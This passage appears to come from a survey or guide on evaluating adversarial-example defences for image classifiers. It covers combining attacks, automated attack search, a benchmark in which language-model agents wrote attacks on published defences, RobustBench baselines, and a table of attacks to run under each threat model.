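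Testers who use several attacks should also score each image by the attack that works best on it, as Athalye and colleagues recommend. Suppose one attack succeeds on the first 50 of 100 images and another succeeds on the other 50. Each alone leaves the model with 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image leaves it with 0%. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues took known attacks apart and recombined the pieces into 576 attacks. The best attack depended on the data, the threat model and whether the target was adversarially trained, so no single attack can stand in for the rest.

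Carlini and colleagues warn that completely ineffective defences could pass every item on their checklist, and that some of the strongest known defences do not pass them all.

### Automating the tester's work

Tramèr's group argued that no automated tool could evaluate defences comprehensively. The group and the designers of AutoAttack had both tested four defences, and the group's own attacks succeeded completely on two that AutoAttack only partly broke. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that searches for a suitable attack on each defence. It found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 models, and did about as well or better on the others. People still have to supply the components the tool uses to build its attacks.

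Language models might be able to write the missing parts. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the code of published defences and asked for working attacks. Of 211 suitable papers with public code, the researchers could reproduce only 46, which gave them 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. An attack counted as successful if it reduced accuracy to less than half its original value.

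Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best result on the real implementations, with 11 of 51 (21%), and broke 13 of the 24 exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises (75%) but only about 13% of the real implementations. The agents had to work through four stages, and the number of real defences on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed each one shows where it got stuck:

| Stage | Defences completed, of 51 |
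|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step FGSM attack | 13 |
| Carry out an iterative PGD attack | 11 |

Much of the difficulty was ordinary software engineering. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Gradient masking also stopped the agents, which never found a remedy when a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction.

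These scores are a poor guide to what automated testing can do now, because they date from March 2025 and much more capable coding agents have appeared since. Even then, an attack run cost about $0.50 to $4 per defence, so a developer could reasonably run an automated attack on every new defence before publishing it and save expert time for the defences that survive.

### The baseline for a secret

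A defence that relies on a secret should do better than one that doesn't. RobustBench, the public ranking of fully disclosed models, provides the comparison. Iijima and colleagues cited its best CIFAR-10 figure as 71% in 2024. The best figure should be at least as high now, unless someone has broken the leading entry, so a new paper should check the current ranking.

Beating that figure with the secret intact is not enough, because the disclosed model was scored under a white-box attack and would do at least as well against an attacker with less information. A fair test would run the same restricted attack on both models. The tester could also add the secret to the disclosed model and measure whether it improves on adversarial training alone. Adding it might make the model worse, as k-Winners-Take-All showed.

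The secret may still be worthwhile if it preserves more of the model's ordinary accuracy, or if a leak is unlikely and the developer can recover from one. The paper should then give the accuracy with and without the secret to show how much depends on it.

The next table lists the attacks a test should include for each change to the white-box setting, in addition to any attack designed for the particular defence.

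| Change to the white-box setting | Attack to run | Access the attack assumes |
|---|---|---|
| None | AutoAttack, then an adaptive attack | Architecture, parameters and defence |
| Parameters withheld | Surrogate attack, then Square Attack, or HopSkipJump if only labels are visible | Queries and similar data or models |
| Parameters retrained | Attack on an ensemble of surrogates or on LGV samples | Old parameters and training data |
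| Fresh random draw at each query | PGD with EOT, attacks on individual members, and repeated submissions | Everything except the next draw |
| Hidden units reordered and locked | Matching to the public checkpoint, then PGD on the recovered copy | Locked weights and public checkpoint |
| Input permuted with a secret key | Trained bypass layer with PGD, and Square Attack on the full system | Weights and training data for the bypass, queries for Square Attack |
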